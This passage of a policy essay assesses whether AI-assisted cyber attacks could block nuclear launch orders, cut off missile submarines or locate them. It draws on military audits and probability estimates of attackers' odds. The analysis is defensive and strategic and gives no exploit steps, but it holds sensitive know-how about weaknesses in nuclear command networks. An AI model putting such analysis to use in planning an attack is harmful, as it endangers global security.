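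These restrictions give defenders limited time. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were 6-7 months behind the leading models in cyber abilities ("Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber"). Anyone with enough computing power can run a downloadable model and remove its safeguards, and no company can monitor how they use it. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model would have matched its April abilities by October or November. A defender with early access to the best models therefore has about half a year to find and fix flaws in its systems before similar abilities become generally available, and less if a hostile state has built a comparable model.

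## Whether those abilities carry over to nuclear command networks

AI's record in cyber attack comes from software that it could examine freely and attack any number of times. An attacker trying to stop a nuclear launch order would have neither advantage. The designs are secret, much of the equipment has no internet connection, and one failed attempt could alert the defenders or start a nuclear crisis. Better AI would help a great deal with some of these obstacles and very little with others.

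There is little public evidence about the networks themselves. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) covers the period after a nuclear attack, but the department has published none of its findings. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, took part in classified cyber assessments of NC3 in fiscal 2019. Its *FY19 Cybersecurity* says only that the department's top leaders heard the results and that the subject then received much more attention. The assessors presumably found something important, but outsiders cannot tell what it was or whether it has been fixed. Outsiders have to reason from how such networks work and from audits of other military systems.

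### Physical isolation

Many senior American officers considered the cyber threat to the existing network "fairly minimal", according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). The essay attributes this more to the network's isolation than to its age. Engineers plugged even new components into an old arrangement of dedicated wires with few connections to the rest of the military or the civilian world. An AI would have to reach these computers before it could break into them.

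However, isolation is seldom complete. The essay warns that organisations often believe two networks are separate when they are not, and that careless staff can carry malicious software across a real gap. Suppliers and maintenance crews also need physical access. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a test in which a weapon system kept out remote intruders but not people who could get near the equipment. A communications network also has to accept signals from outside to work. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple attacks by radio had critically disrupted military missions. Those tests show that attackers can reach a system that is off the internet, but they covered military systems in general, so they do not show that NC3 has the same weakness.

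AI could help an intelligence service study a target's suppliers and staff, and could find flaws in a product before anyone installs it. But someone would still have to get the malicious software across the air gap, often at a time the attacker could not choose. Once inside, the software might have no way to report back or receive new instructions. This would remove much of what makes AI effective against ordinary networks, where it can see the result of each step before choosing the next. The malicious software could include a small AI model, but the strongest models need far more computing power than old command equipment is likely to have.

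### Secret designs and old equipment

Secrecy is a weaker barrier than isolation, because a state has to steal a design only once. DOT&E concluded that past breaches of defence contractors had exposed extensive information that could help an adversary disrupt important military systems. Analysts might once have needed years to sort through a large set of stolen files. AI is good at this kind of reading, so it could make both old and new thefts more useful.

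AI has had less exposure to rare military software than to common browsers and operating systems, but military systems are often less unusual than they seem. GAO reported that many weapon systems use commercial and open-source software, with any flaws it contains. An attacker can study that software without stealing anything. The unusual parts may also contain flaws that outsiders have never had a chance to find and report.

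Old equipment can help either attackers or defenders. Hays writes that analogue equipment is less exposed to some modern attacks, and even a very capable AI can't find a software flaw in a circuit that runs no software. Hays sees more risk where old equipment connects to new digital components. Old digital equipment may also have known flaws that nobody has fixed, for the same reasons that power stations are slow to install updates.

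Herbert Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) points out that the existing American network has not failed catastrophically since 1985. Operators have had decades to find and correct its faults. This record is good evidence that the network can cope with accidents and ordinary breakdowns, but weaker evidence that it could withstand a deliberate attack, because it may never have faced a serious attempt by a capable enemy to disable it.

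### Staying undetected for years

An attacker cannot know years ahead when a crisis will come, so its access has to last. Suppose it needs access to five separate systems and has a 5 per cent chance each month of losing access to each one, because someone discovers the intrusion or replaces the equipment. After two years, the chance of still having access to a particular system is 0.95^24, or about 29 per cent, and the chance of still having access to all five is about 0.2 per cent. If AI cut the monthly risk to 1 per cent, the chance of keeping all five would rise to about 30 per cent.

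That would be a very large improvement, but the intruder would still probably lose at least one of the five. An intruder that can regain lost access has better odds than this calculation suggests. The odds are worse if the five intrusions have enough in common that a defender who finds one can find the rest. The intruder also has to check which intrusions are still working, and each check gives the defender another chance to notice.

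Audits suggest that defenders have often failed to notice intrusions. GAO described one test team that worked inside a weapon system undetected for several weeks. Another team briefly disabled a system by restarting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. By fiscal 2022, DOT&E judged that years of assessments supported assuming intruders were already inside Defense Department networks. These findings also concern military systems in general, and an isolated system with a few trained operators might be easier to monitor.

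AI may help the defender more than the intruder. In several of GAO's cases, the system had recorded the intrusion, but nobody had read the records. In another, warnings were so common that operators had begun to ignore them. A program that checked every record against normal behaviour would deal with both problems, provided the intruder could not alter the records first. Defenders can also replace equipment or change settings even when they have not detected an intrusion, and the intruder may not learn of the change until the attack fails.

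### Rehearsing on a model

An attacker can practise on ordinary companies, moving to another when an attempt fails. Against NC3, it would have to rehearse on a model of the target, built from what its spies had learned about the equipment, software versions, settings and connections. The model would also have to include what operators do when something stops working. An attack that succeeded in rehearsal could still fail on the real network, because rehearsing doesn't test whether the model is accurate.

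Suppose an attack depends on 40 details of the target, and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent and a single one is enough to make the attack fail, the chance that the attacker's model of the target is good enough is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent. A thousand successful rehearsals would not raise that figure, because every rehearsal would use the same model.

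AI could improve the odds in two ways. It might raise the chance of being right about each detail to 99.5 per cent by reading stolen documents more thoroughly and noticing contradictions between them. It could also test attacks on thousands of possible versions of the target and look for an attack that works on nearly all of them, so that the result depended on ten details instead of 40.

| | 40 details matter | 10 details matter |
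|---|---|---|
| 98% chance of being right about each | 45% | 82% |
| 99.5% chance of being right about each | 82% | 95% |

AI could in theory raise an attack's chance of success from poor to good, but the attacker would not know which cell of the table applied to it. To learn whether its information was really 99.5 per cent accurate, it would have to compare the model with the real network, which it cannot safely do. Some details, such as a hurried repair or an officer's habit of picking up the telephone when a screen goes blank, may not be in any document. The defender can also change details or plant false ones, as Geist and Blumenthal suggest for missile launchers.

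Even the owners of military systems have trouble with such models. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends simulation because nobody can stage every combat situation, but insists that testers keep checking its predictions against physical tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few major weapon programmes had built a full digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that changes as the real one does. Some had decided against it. The team replacing the B-52 bomber's engines, for example, considered a digital twin outside its project's scope, so GAO's finding is weak evidence of how hard one is to build. But an attacker would have to build one from stolen fragments, without the full access that owners have.

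Attackers can sometimes build a good enough model of their target. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010, reached control equipment with no internet connection, and its makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. But they were attacking one kind of machine at one site, and they could do useful damage over months without having to succeed on any particular day. An attack on launch orders would have to affect many kinds of equipment within the same few hours.

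An attack timed to coincide with nuclear strikes would be even harder to model. According to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, nobody has ever tested the American network from end to end in a real nuclear environment. Its owners therefore cannot be sure how it would behave, which gives them reason to worry but also gives an attacker reason to doubt its own predictions.

### One flaw in several backups

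Suppose a launch order can travel over five links, and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of disabling each one. If the five results are independent, the chance of disabling all five is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the attacker would fail to block the order about two times in five.

The calculation changes if the links share a weakness. A common-mode failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent backups at once. If all five links depend on the same flawed component, and the attacker has a 0.9 chance of exploiting it, the chance of disabling all five is also 0.9. If the links are only partly dependent on each other, the chance falls between that figure and the one for fully independent links. For instance, there might be a 0.5 chance that a shared flaw disables every link, and otherwise a separate 0.8 chance of disabling each one. The attacker's chance against any single link is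 then still 0.9, and the chance of disabling all five is about 0.66.

A shared flaw matters much more when each link is hard to attack.

| Chance of disabling each link | All five, if independent | All five, if they share one flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 123 times |

A government with five well-protected links might reasonably put its chance of losing them all at one in several hundred, when a part nobody had considered raised it to nearly one in three.

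Adding a sixth link that works on a different principle from the other five helps, even if it is slow and carries very little data. If the attacker has a 0.9 chance of disabling the first five through a shared flaw, and an independent 0.2 chance of disabling the sixth, its chance of disabling all six is 0.18. Adding more links of the same kind would not help, because they would fail with the first five.

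Using different designs costs more, and each design may be less secure because fewer experts maintain it. Even so, diversity is usually safer. If an attacker had an independent 80% chance of disabling each of five different links, the chance of all five failing would be about 33%. If five identical links had stronger protection but shared a flaw that the attacker had a 50% chance of exploiting, the chance of all five failing would be 50%.

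The United States has varied its backups for this reason. Hays describes aircraft whose crews can send launch commands to missile silos if the ground centres fail, so that no single part of the command system is essential. But links that use different technology may share a supplier, a power source or a location. Hays also warns that many important ground facilities are clustered in a few areas, where one natural disaster or attack could affect several.

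In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for an hour because someone had installed a circuit card incorrectly. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* cites this as a sign of what a deliberate attack might do. The incident shows that a fault in one part can cut crews off from 50 missiles in separate silos at the same time. However, no attacker caused it, and a launch order might still have reached the missiles, since aircraft can provide another route.

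AI makes common-mode failure more worrying because a model that discovers a weakness in a widely used component has discovered it in every system that contains the component. The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are an extreme case, since they affect every product that uses the same encryption method. Nothing public connects them with nuclear command. But a discovery of that kind could matter more to NC3 than many flaws in separate products, because it might defeat backups that the designers had assumed were independent.

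An attacker would still need a way to reach every link and a way to turn the flaw into a loss of service. The defender can also look for shared components first, and has the advantage of knowing what is in its own network, though that knowledge may be incomplete. Pentagon officials told GAO for its 2018 report that programme offices might not know which industrial control systems their weapons contained.

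### What auditors have found in other weapons

The audits suggest that military equipment isn't necessarily much harder to break into than commercial equipment. GAO's 2018 review covered tests from 2012 to 2017. In nearly every weapon system then under development, testers found flaws that could have stopped it from doing its job. One two-person team took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. Another team found that engineers had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

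Testers probably missed many other flaws. Some systems had never been tested, and DOT&E reported in fiscal 2019 that none of its test teams could routinely match the capabilities of an advanced state. Most exercises also did not let the teams cause serious damage, so nobody learned whether the operators could recover from it. However, the systems were still in development, and engineers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. GAO did not identify the weapons, so its findings cannot give a failure rate for NC3.

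GAO's July 2026 assessment suggests that early cyber testing is still not routine. Fewer major programmes than the year before completed important cyber assessments before the milestones those assessments should inform. Of 19 programmes on a faster route meant to produce results within five years, only four had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. Most programmes also had no plan for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside.

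The assessment covers new missile-warning satellites and the aircraft that will relay orders to submarines, but does not give separate totals for nuclear systems. Its figures also measure whether programmes followed guidance, which only indirectly indicates how many flaws they have. Late testing matters mainly because a flaw costs more to fix once the design is complete. GAO (2026) reported separately in June that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight, so there may also be fewer people to catch such problems.

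These audits are good evidence that a capable intruder could find flaws and use them to get into a weapon system, but they provide much less evidence about whether the intruder could disable several independent systems on a chosen day.

### New equipment and new exposure

The American network will lose some of the isolation that protects it today as the United States modernises its systems. The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons Must Be Safe from Cyber Threats* counts at least 46 American nuclear modernisation programmes and reports an estimate that nine in ten will add or upgrade digital components. In 2014, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that the military was replacing dedicated wires with a network that uses internet technology. Military leaders also want nuclear and conventional forces to share information more easily, which will mean more connections between them.

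Lin thinks complexity will be at least as large a problem as connection. A system that does more usually needs more software, which gives an attacker more places to look for a flaw and makes the system harder to check. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. AI could help an attacker most here, because it is already good at searching large amounts of complicated software. It could help the owner for the same reason, if the owner searches the software before the equipment enters service.

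New equipment also has no record of surviving faults. The essay recommends running old and new systems side by side for a long time and comparing their results. It also proposes that designers identify the fewest functions nuclear command needs and build them into a simple, entirely separate backup. This backup would be the sixth link in the earlier example. It would have to stay simple, though the essay predicts that users will keep asking for more features.

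Each new component brings its own suppliers, any of which could pass on a flaw by accident or because an intruder had tampered with its product. A supplier's mistake can reach an isolated network through a routine delivery, and can affect several links at once if they use the same part. AI can help the buyer inspect software, but inspection is harder when the supplier will not hand over the code. GAO found in 2018 that such refusals had prevented some tests.

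Commercial satellites could make nuclear command networks both more resilient and more exposed to cyber attack. A large constellation is harder to destroy than a few military satellites. But satellites from one company may run the same software under the same ground control, so a single cyber attack might disable them all. The company also serves customers to whom no military would give access to its own equipment. Commercial data already contributes to missile warning. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a system called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors for the command that watches for attacks on North America. It is less clear how far launch orders will ever depend on commercial links.

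Pathfinder is also an example of AI inside NC3. Mishra and Reiner write that most such components do one narrow job, such as recognising a missile launch or predicting when equipment will need repair. Planners have traditionally preferred programs that always give the same answer to the same input, because engineers can check them. More flexible AI would be harder to check. It would also have a weakness that older software does not, since an adversary might mislead it by influencing the data it learns from or observes, without breaking into the network.

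The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop where 30 specialists discussed this risk. They thought much of the American network was too old to use modern AI soon, which leaves time to set rules. They also knew of no official guidance for deciding where to use it. For now, the risk is mostly to warning and analysis. A misled AI component might cause a false alarm or hide a real attack, but it would not stop orders travelling over links that do not use AI. The danger would grow if the same model served several functions, or if operators forgot how to work without it.

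### Cheaper, newly possible or reliable

AI very probably makes the early stages of an attack on nuclear command easier. Intelligence services can use it to sort stolen documents, study suppliers and look for flaws in the commercial products used in NC3. No public source shows this being done against a real nuclear network, but AI already does such similar work elsewhere that it would be surprising if none of it carried over.

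It is harder to say whether AI makes anything newly possible. The best candidate is finding a flaw that several backups share, especially one in mathematics or in a component that human experts had examined for years without finding anything. AI has made discoveries of this kind in cryptography. It is unknown whether a flaw exists that would disable several nuclear command links, and a state that found one would have strong reasons to keep it secret. A cautious defender should assume that such a flaw could be found and replace shared components where possible.

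Nothing public suggests that AI could make such an attack reliable enough for a leader to risk the country's survival on it. The attacker would have to reach the right systems, keep its access, understand the systems correctly and disable every communication route at nearly the same time. If these four steps are independent, the attacker would need about a 97 per cent chance of success at each to have a 90 per cent chance of completing them all. AI might eventually achieve that, but the attacker could not confirm it without testing the attack on the real network. Even a completely successful attack would leave intact the target country's arrangements for launching without orders from the capital.

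Delay is a more realistic aim. An attacker that wanted only to slow a decision by an hour could leave some links working and would not have to keep its access as long once the attack began. Delay would help the attacker most against silo-based missiles that the victim meant to launch on warning, where even ten minutes could matter.

The conclusion is also less certain for countries with small networks. If an attacker has a 0.9 chance of disabling each independent link, the chance of cutting every link is 0.59 with five links but 0.81 with two. India and Pakistan have few command centres and may be closer to the two-link case, though outsiders know even less about their backups than about American ones. A simpler network may contain fewer flaws for AI to find, but any flaw an attacker finds is likely to disable a larger share of it.

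## Whether cutting off submarines would prevent retaliation

A country could lose the missiles in its silos if a cyber attack delayed its launch order by an hour. A missile submarine can still fire days or weeks later, as long as an order reaches it or its crew is allowed to act without one. Cutting off submarines would therefore prevent retaliation only if they stayed cut off until the attacker had found them all, or if their crews could not act without a message.

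### How orders reach a submerged submarine

Seawater conducts electricity, so radio waves fade quickly in it, though lower frequencies go deeper. In typical seawater, a signal falls to 37 per cent of its strength over roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz.

| Frequency | Use | Distance over which the signal falls to 37 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million hertz | FM radio | 2.5 centimetres |
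| 20,000 hertz | Very low frequency messages to submarines | 1.8 metres |
| 76 hertz | An American system that ran from 1989 to 2004 | 29 metres |

A powerful very low frequency transmitter can reach a submarine tens of metres underwater. But such low frequencies carry little information, so navies send short coded messages instead of speech. The United States also had an extremely low frequency system, at 76 hertz, which reached deeper but was even slower. It closed that system after very low frequency equipment improved. Russia and India have also built extremely low frequency transmitters.

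A 20,000-hertz radio wave is 15 kilometres long, so transmitting it takes a very large antenna. Shore stations are therefore few and hard to hide, and a navy has to expect to lose them in a nuclear war. Aircraft trailing long wires can then take over. Satellites and ordinary radio can also reach a submarine, but only if the crew puts an antenna at or near the surface, which makes the submarine easier to detect.

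Missile submarines receive messages but rarely send them. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is an account of British nuclear command by a retired rear admiral who helped manage it. Gower writes that a British missile submarine would transmit only if it could no longer carry out its nuclear role, and that Britain could not accept any command system that needed a reply. Because the crew does not acknowledge orders, an attacker trying to block them cannot easily tell whether one got through.

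### Delaying an order

Britain normally keeps its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire, and the submarine's missiles have had no targets set since 1994. At that readiness, an hour's delay in reaching the submarine would make almost no difference, though the prime minister can order higher readiness in a crisis. AI might lengthen a delay by finding faults in several communication links or confusing the people repairing them, but the defender would need to get only one message through.

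The attacker gains from a delay mainly if it can find and sink the submarines in the meantime. The table shows the attacker's chance of sinking all of them before the delay ends at two invented search rates, assuming that each search succeeds or fails independently.

| Length of delay | One submarine, 5% chance per day | Eight submarines, 5% chance per day | One submarine, 50% chance per day | Eight submarines, 50% chance per day |
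|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | Almost 0 | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 1 day | 5% | Almost 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 7 days | 30% | Under 0.01% | 99% | 94% |
| 30 days | 79% | 14% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At the slower rate, cutting off eight submarines for a week would achieve almost nothing. It would be much more dangerous for a country with one submarine at sea, as Britain often has. The attacker would also have to block every link for the whole week. If the defender had a 30 per cent chance each day of restoring at least one link, the attacker would have only about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding.

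Delay could also give an attacker time to fire weapons that the submarine's missiles might otherwise have destroyed. The victim's surviving leaders might decide during the delay that retaliation no longer served any purpose, but a leader planning a first strike could hardly count on that.

### Learning where the submarines are

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might help an attacker hack the systems that states use to track and communicate with their own submarines. Hacking these systems could be more useful to the attacker than delaying a launch order, because it would speed up the search for the submarines. An intruder could also steal the information in peacetime without disabling anything, and could sometimes check it by looking for the submarine, while an attacker trying to block launch orders would have no similar check.

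AI could combine information such as maintenance schedules and records of past patrols to estimate when submarines sail and where they tend to go. But crews seldom transmit, so headquarters may know only a submarine's patrol area. In that case, an intruder could not steal its exact position from headquarters.

Exact positions also go out of date quickly. A submarine moving at five knots can travel about 220 kilometres in a day, so a day-old position leaves an area of about 155,000 square kilometres to search. After a week, the area is about 7.6 million square kilometres. A stolen patrol area would stay useful longer but be much less precise.

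The defender can keep patrol plans off shared networks, limit who sees them and let commanders choose their own routes. It could also plant false plans. A leak would therefore be most dangerous if the attacker had continuing access to new information or already had sensors that could search a patrol area quickly.

### Forging an order

A forged launch order would be of little use to a country planning a first strike, because it would cause the retaliation the country wanted to avoid. A forged order to stand down would be more useful. A third party might forge a launch order to start a war between two countries. A stream of convincing fakes might also make a crew doubt a real order.

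AI can imitate a leader's voice or writing, but that would not be enough to fool a submarine crew. In Gower's account of the British system, the prime minister authenticates the order, and two people handle it at every stage on its way to the submarine. Two officers on board, neither of them the commander, then authenticate and decode it using two separate sets of cryptographic material. Practice messages use separate encryption so that nobody can mistake one for a real order.

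A random code locked in a safe does not depend on a mathematical problem that AI might solve, so an attacker would have to steal or guess it. AI's recent discoveries in cryptography would matter more if both sets of material depended on the same flawed mathematics. Public sources do not show how much each navy relies on random codes of this kind.

A crew may also compare an order with what it knows about the outside world. Robert Forsyth, who served as second-in-command and as commander in Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, wrote in a published reply to Gower that he and his fellow officer had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gap in Britain's security. An officer who thinks as Forsyth did could block a launch based on a perfectly forged order, but could also refuse a genuine one.

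A leader may be easier to deceive than a submarine's crew. If AI-generated evidence persuaded a president that an attack had begun, the president might send a real order, and authentication would not stop it. A policy statement in the American defence act for 2025, which Hays quotes, says that AI should not compromise the "validation of communication from command authorities". That principle does not cover a genuine order based on false evidence.

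### Blocking every order

To block every order, an attacker would have to disrupt shore transmitters, aircraft and satellites, which work in different ways. AI could help most by finding a flaw that several of them shared. It would help much less against an aircraft already in the air that could send the order by itself.

Gower writes that British orders travel over several paths, at least one of which can survive a devastating nuclear attack. The main links carry routine messages on every patrol, so operators have a good chance of noticing ordinary faults. According to Gower, the network never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years.

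Gower does not give the number of tests. If there had been 1,000, a perfect record would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But that figure would apply only to peacetime, since nobody has tested the whole system after a nuclear attack. Gower also helped to run the system, and secrecy rules prevent him from publishing the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether his confidence in it is justified.

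Blocking messages could even make retaliation harder to stop, because an attacker that cut the links after a launch order had gone out might prevent the government from cancelling it. Nobody can recall or destroy a British missile after launch. Gower says that officials would advise a prime minister with any doubts to wait until the last safe moment before giving the order, because a later cancellation might not arrive in time.

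### Britain's letters of last resort

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. In a crisis, the prime minister can name deputies to take over that power if he or she dies. If an attack kills the prime minister and all the deputies, or destroys the means of sending an order, the submarine's commander can open the prime minister's sealed letter.

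The existence of these letters of last resort is well documented. Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015) reproduces a written answer in which David Cameron, then prime minister, confirmed that each new prime minister sends written instructions to the commanders of the missile submarines. On the day Andy Burnham took office, Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) described writing these instructions as one of a new prime minister's least known but most important tasks.

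The letters' contents are secret. The Guardian reported in 2016 that the options were said to include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining the American command if it still existed, and leaving the decision to the commander. Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026) that the Ministry of Defence does not keep letters after a new prime minister replaces them. A month later, the Cabinet Office confirmed that it held information about the options but refused to release it on national security grounds, according to Pashby's *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders* (2026).

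Accounts of the history also differ somewhat. Gower writes that last-resort arrangements have existed since Britain first put nuclear missiles on submarines in the 1960s. Forsyth, who left the navy in 1981, recalls that Polaris officers already knew what they would have to do, and says the letters came later.

In reply to a request for information, the Ministry of Defence (2019) would not say how a new letter reaches a submarine already at sea. If the letter can be delivered only when the submarine returns, the crew could carry a former prime minister's instructions for months.

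British missiles have no coded locks that someone ashore must open. Gower says one can infer that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. An attacker could therefore cut every link and still face retaliation. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of cutting off the submarine, and thought the prime minister's letter to the commander equally likely to lead to a launch or not, its chance of escaping retaliation would be only 45 per cent. The letter can deter an attack even if the prime minister has secretly ordered the commander not to fire.

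Radio silence alone is not supposed to cause a launch. Before opening the letter, the commander must complete a long series of checks to establish whether a devastating attack has taken place. The checks reportedly cover ordinary British broadcasts as well as naval signals. If an attacker disabled military communications without devastating the country, the submarine would probably still be waiting for orders.

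### Russia's Perimeter system

The Soviet Union addressed the same problem with a more technical system, called Perimeter. Blair (1993) described it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details. In Blair's account, the military's general staff would switch the system on in a crisis by sending it part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles. If the system then lost contact with the general staff and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, it would form a launch order. Rockets would broadcast the order as they flew over the missile fields, and the missiles there could fire without any action by their local crews.

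The evidence that this equipment existed is strong. American intelligence tracked a Soviet test in November 1984 in which one of the rockets relayed an order to a missile, which then launched. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still operational.

People who knew the Soviet programme disagree about how automatic it was. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former senior officer in the missile forces, said in 1992 that it could launch every missile even if all the leaders were dead. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the general staff, said Soviet leaders had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, said it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision. In his 1993 article, Blair mentioned only a small team carrying out mechanical tasks,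 but by 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic. Most later accounts support a role for human judgement.

Perimeter's role for submarines is less clear. Blair describes rockets sending orders to missiles on land, and mentions separate underground command posts with antennas for reaching deeply submerged submarines. A New York Times news report from the same year said that Perimeter's order could also reach submarines through radio relays. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that Russia might retaliate after losing its leaders, but weaker evidence that a Russian submarine could fire after losing every communication link.

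### Crews that cannot fire without a message

Losing contact with a submarine matters much more if the crew needs a code from outside to launch its missiles. The submarine may survive with all its missiles, but the crew cannot use them until it receives the code. An attacker could then prevent retaliation by blocking the message or by destroying every place that holds the code.

Blair wrote that the Russian general staff held unlock codes to stop lower-ranking officers from launching missiles without permission. This helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted Perimeter, since destroying the general staff might otherwise have left the missiles unusable. Blair also wrote that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed for a full attack, so they would still have the codes if the president were killed.

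The United States relied more on people than on machinery. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair presumed in 1993 that these arrangements were still in force. But an officer with that authority would need a working link to any submarine whose crew could not fire without an order.

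There is less public evidence about other countries. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarises a workshop of 50 specialists who found that the nine nuclear-armed states have dissimilar command systems and no common standards. British practice is therefore a poor guide to what a Chinese or Indian crew could do. China has long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which suggests that its leaders value central control. If they keep the same control over submarines, China would depend more on communications with them than Britain does.

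### The risks of delegating authority

A government can make its submarines less dependent on communications by delegating launch authority in advance, but this makes unauthorised or mistaken use more likely. British submarines have no coded locks, so the main barrier to an unauthorised launch is the crew and the procedures they follow. The prime minister's letter of instructions is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, but the crew does not physically need it to fire.

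Even a small added risk of a mistaken launch could outweigh the benefit of delegation. If delegation reduced the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent, and a mistaken launch would be as bad as an attack, delegation would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one mistaken launch in 5,000 years. Nobody can measure either risk that precisely. A country with several submarines and reliable links would gain less from delegation than one with a single vulnerable transmitter, because its rivals already have good reason to expect retaliation.

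Requiring two signs of an attack makes a mistaken launch less likely. The arrangements Blair described in both countries depended on lost contact with the leadership and evidence of nuclear explosions. If each sign appeared falsely on one day in ten years, and the two were independent, both would appear on the same day about once in 36,500 years. If a single fault or intrusion could produce both, that might happen as often as once in ten years. An AI-assisted attack that cut communications and corrupted sensor data could therefore cause a launch even if it was meant to prevent one.

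Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a nuclear crisis. Yarynich believed Perimeter could also reduce the danger, because a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true.

The same reasoning favours delegating to submarine commanders rather than to silo crews, because a commander can wait for several kinds of evidence and spend days checking it.

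## Whether AI can find ballistic missile submarines

A missile submarine that has lost contact with its government may still retaliate, so an attacker could not feel safe without finding it. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez, who studied the problem at MIT, assessed the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines. He found that only one use of AI would improve detection, the analysis of data from passive sonar, which finds a vessel by listening for the sound it makes. He expects the gains to be gradual and thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Other researchers expect AI to make the oceans "transparent", some of them as early as the 2030s. They disagree mostly about whether better computing can make up for how little evidence a quiet submarine leaves in the water.

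### Why navies search with sound

*Climate Change and Military Power* (Gilli et al., 2024) reports that radar and other electromagnetic waves reach between a few centimetres and about 100 metres into the sea, while sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres and sometimes thousands. A nuclear-powered submarine always makes some sound, because its machinery vibrates and its propeller churns the water.

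A listener has to pick out that sound from the noise of ships, waves and sea life. Engineers measure both in decibels (dB), a scale on which an extra 6 dB means about four times the intensity and an extra 20 dB means a hundred times. In simplified form, passive sonar detects a submarine when:

source level − transmission loss − background noise + processing gain ≥ detection threshold

The source level is the submarine's own noise, and transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener. Processing gain is what the listener recovers by combining signals from many underwater microphones (hydrophones) and averaging over time. The detection threshold is the margin the listener requires before reporting a submarine.

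In the simplest case, sound spreads out over a growing sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance weakens the sound by 6 dB. A listener who can detect sounds 6 dB fainter can therefore hear the same submarine twice as far away, but making the submarine 6 dB quieter cancels that gain.

The table applies this to a network of fixed sensors covering 10 million square kilometres, which is only part of the area open to American missile submarines. A sensor with a range of r covers an area of πr², so a sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres.

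| Change in the listener's favour | Detection range | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 5 km | 127,000 |
| None | 10 km | 32,000 |
| +6 dB | 20 km | 8,000 |
| +12 dB | 40 km | 2,000 |

These figures are minimums, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, which takes about a fifth more sensors. An improvement of 6 dB would cut the number of sensors by three-quarters, but the remaining 8,000 would still need power and a way to report from the middle of the ocean.

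Local conditions can matter more than an improvement of that size. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites measurements off China's Hainan island in which transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 dB with small changes in direction. If sound spreads evenly, an extra 20 dB of loss would reduce a 10-kilometre detection range to one kilometre. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can also differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

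### Detecting a submarine once and tracking it for weeks

Each sensor's readings must be repeatedly classified as a submarine or noise. If 32,000 sensors each produce one classification a minute, that makes about 46 million a day. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, the network would produce about 46 false alarms a day. Operators could make the sensors more sensitive to catch fainter sounds, but if that raised the chance of a false alarm to one in 10,000, there would be about 4,600 a day. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the network would miss the quietest submarines.

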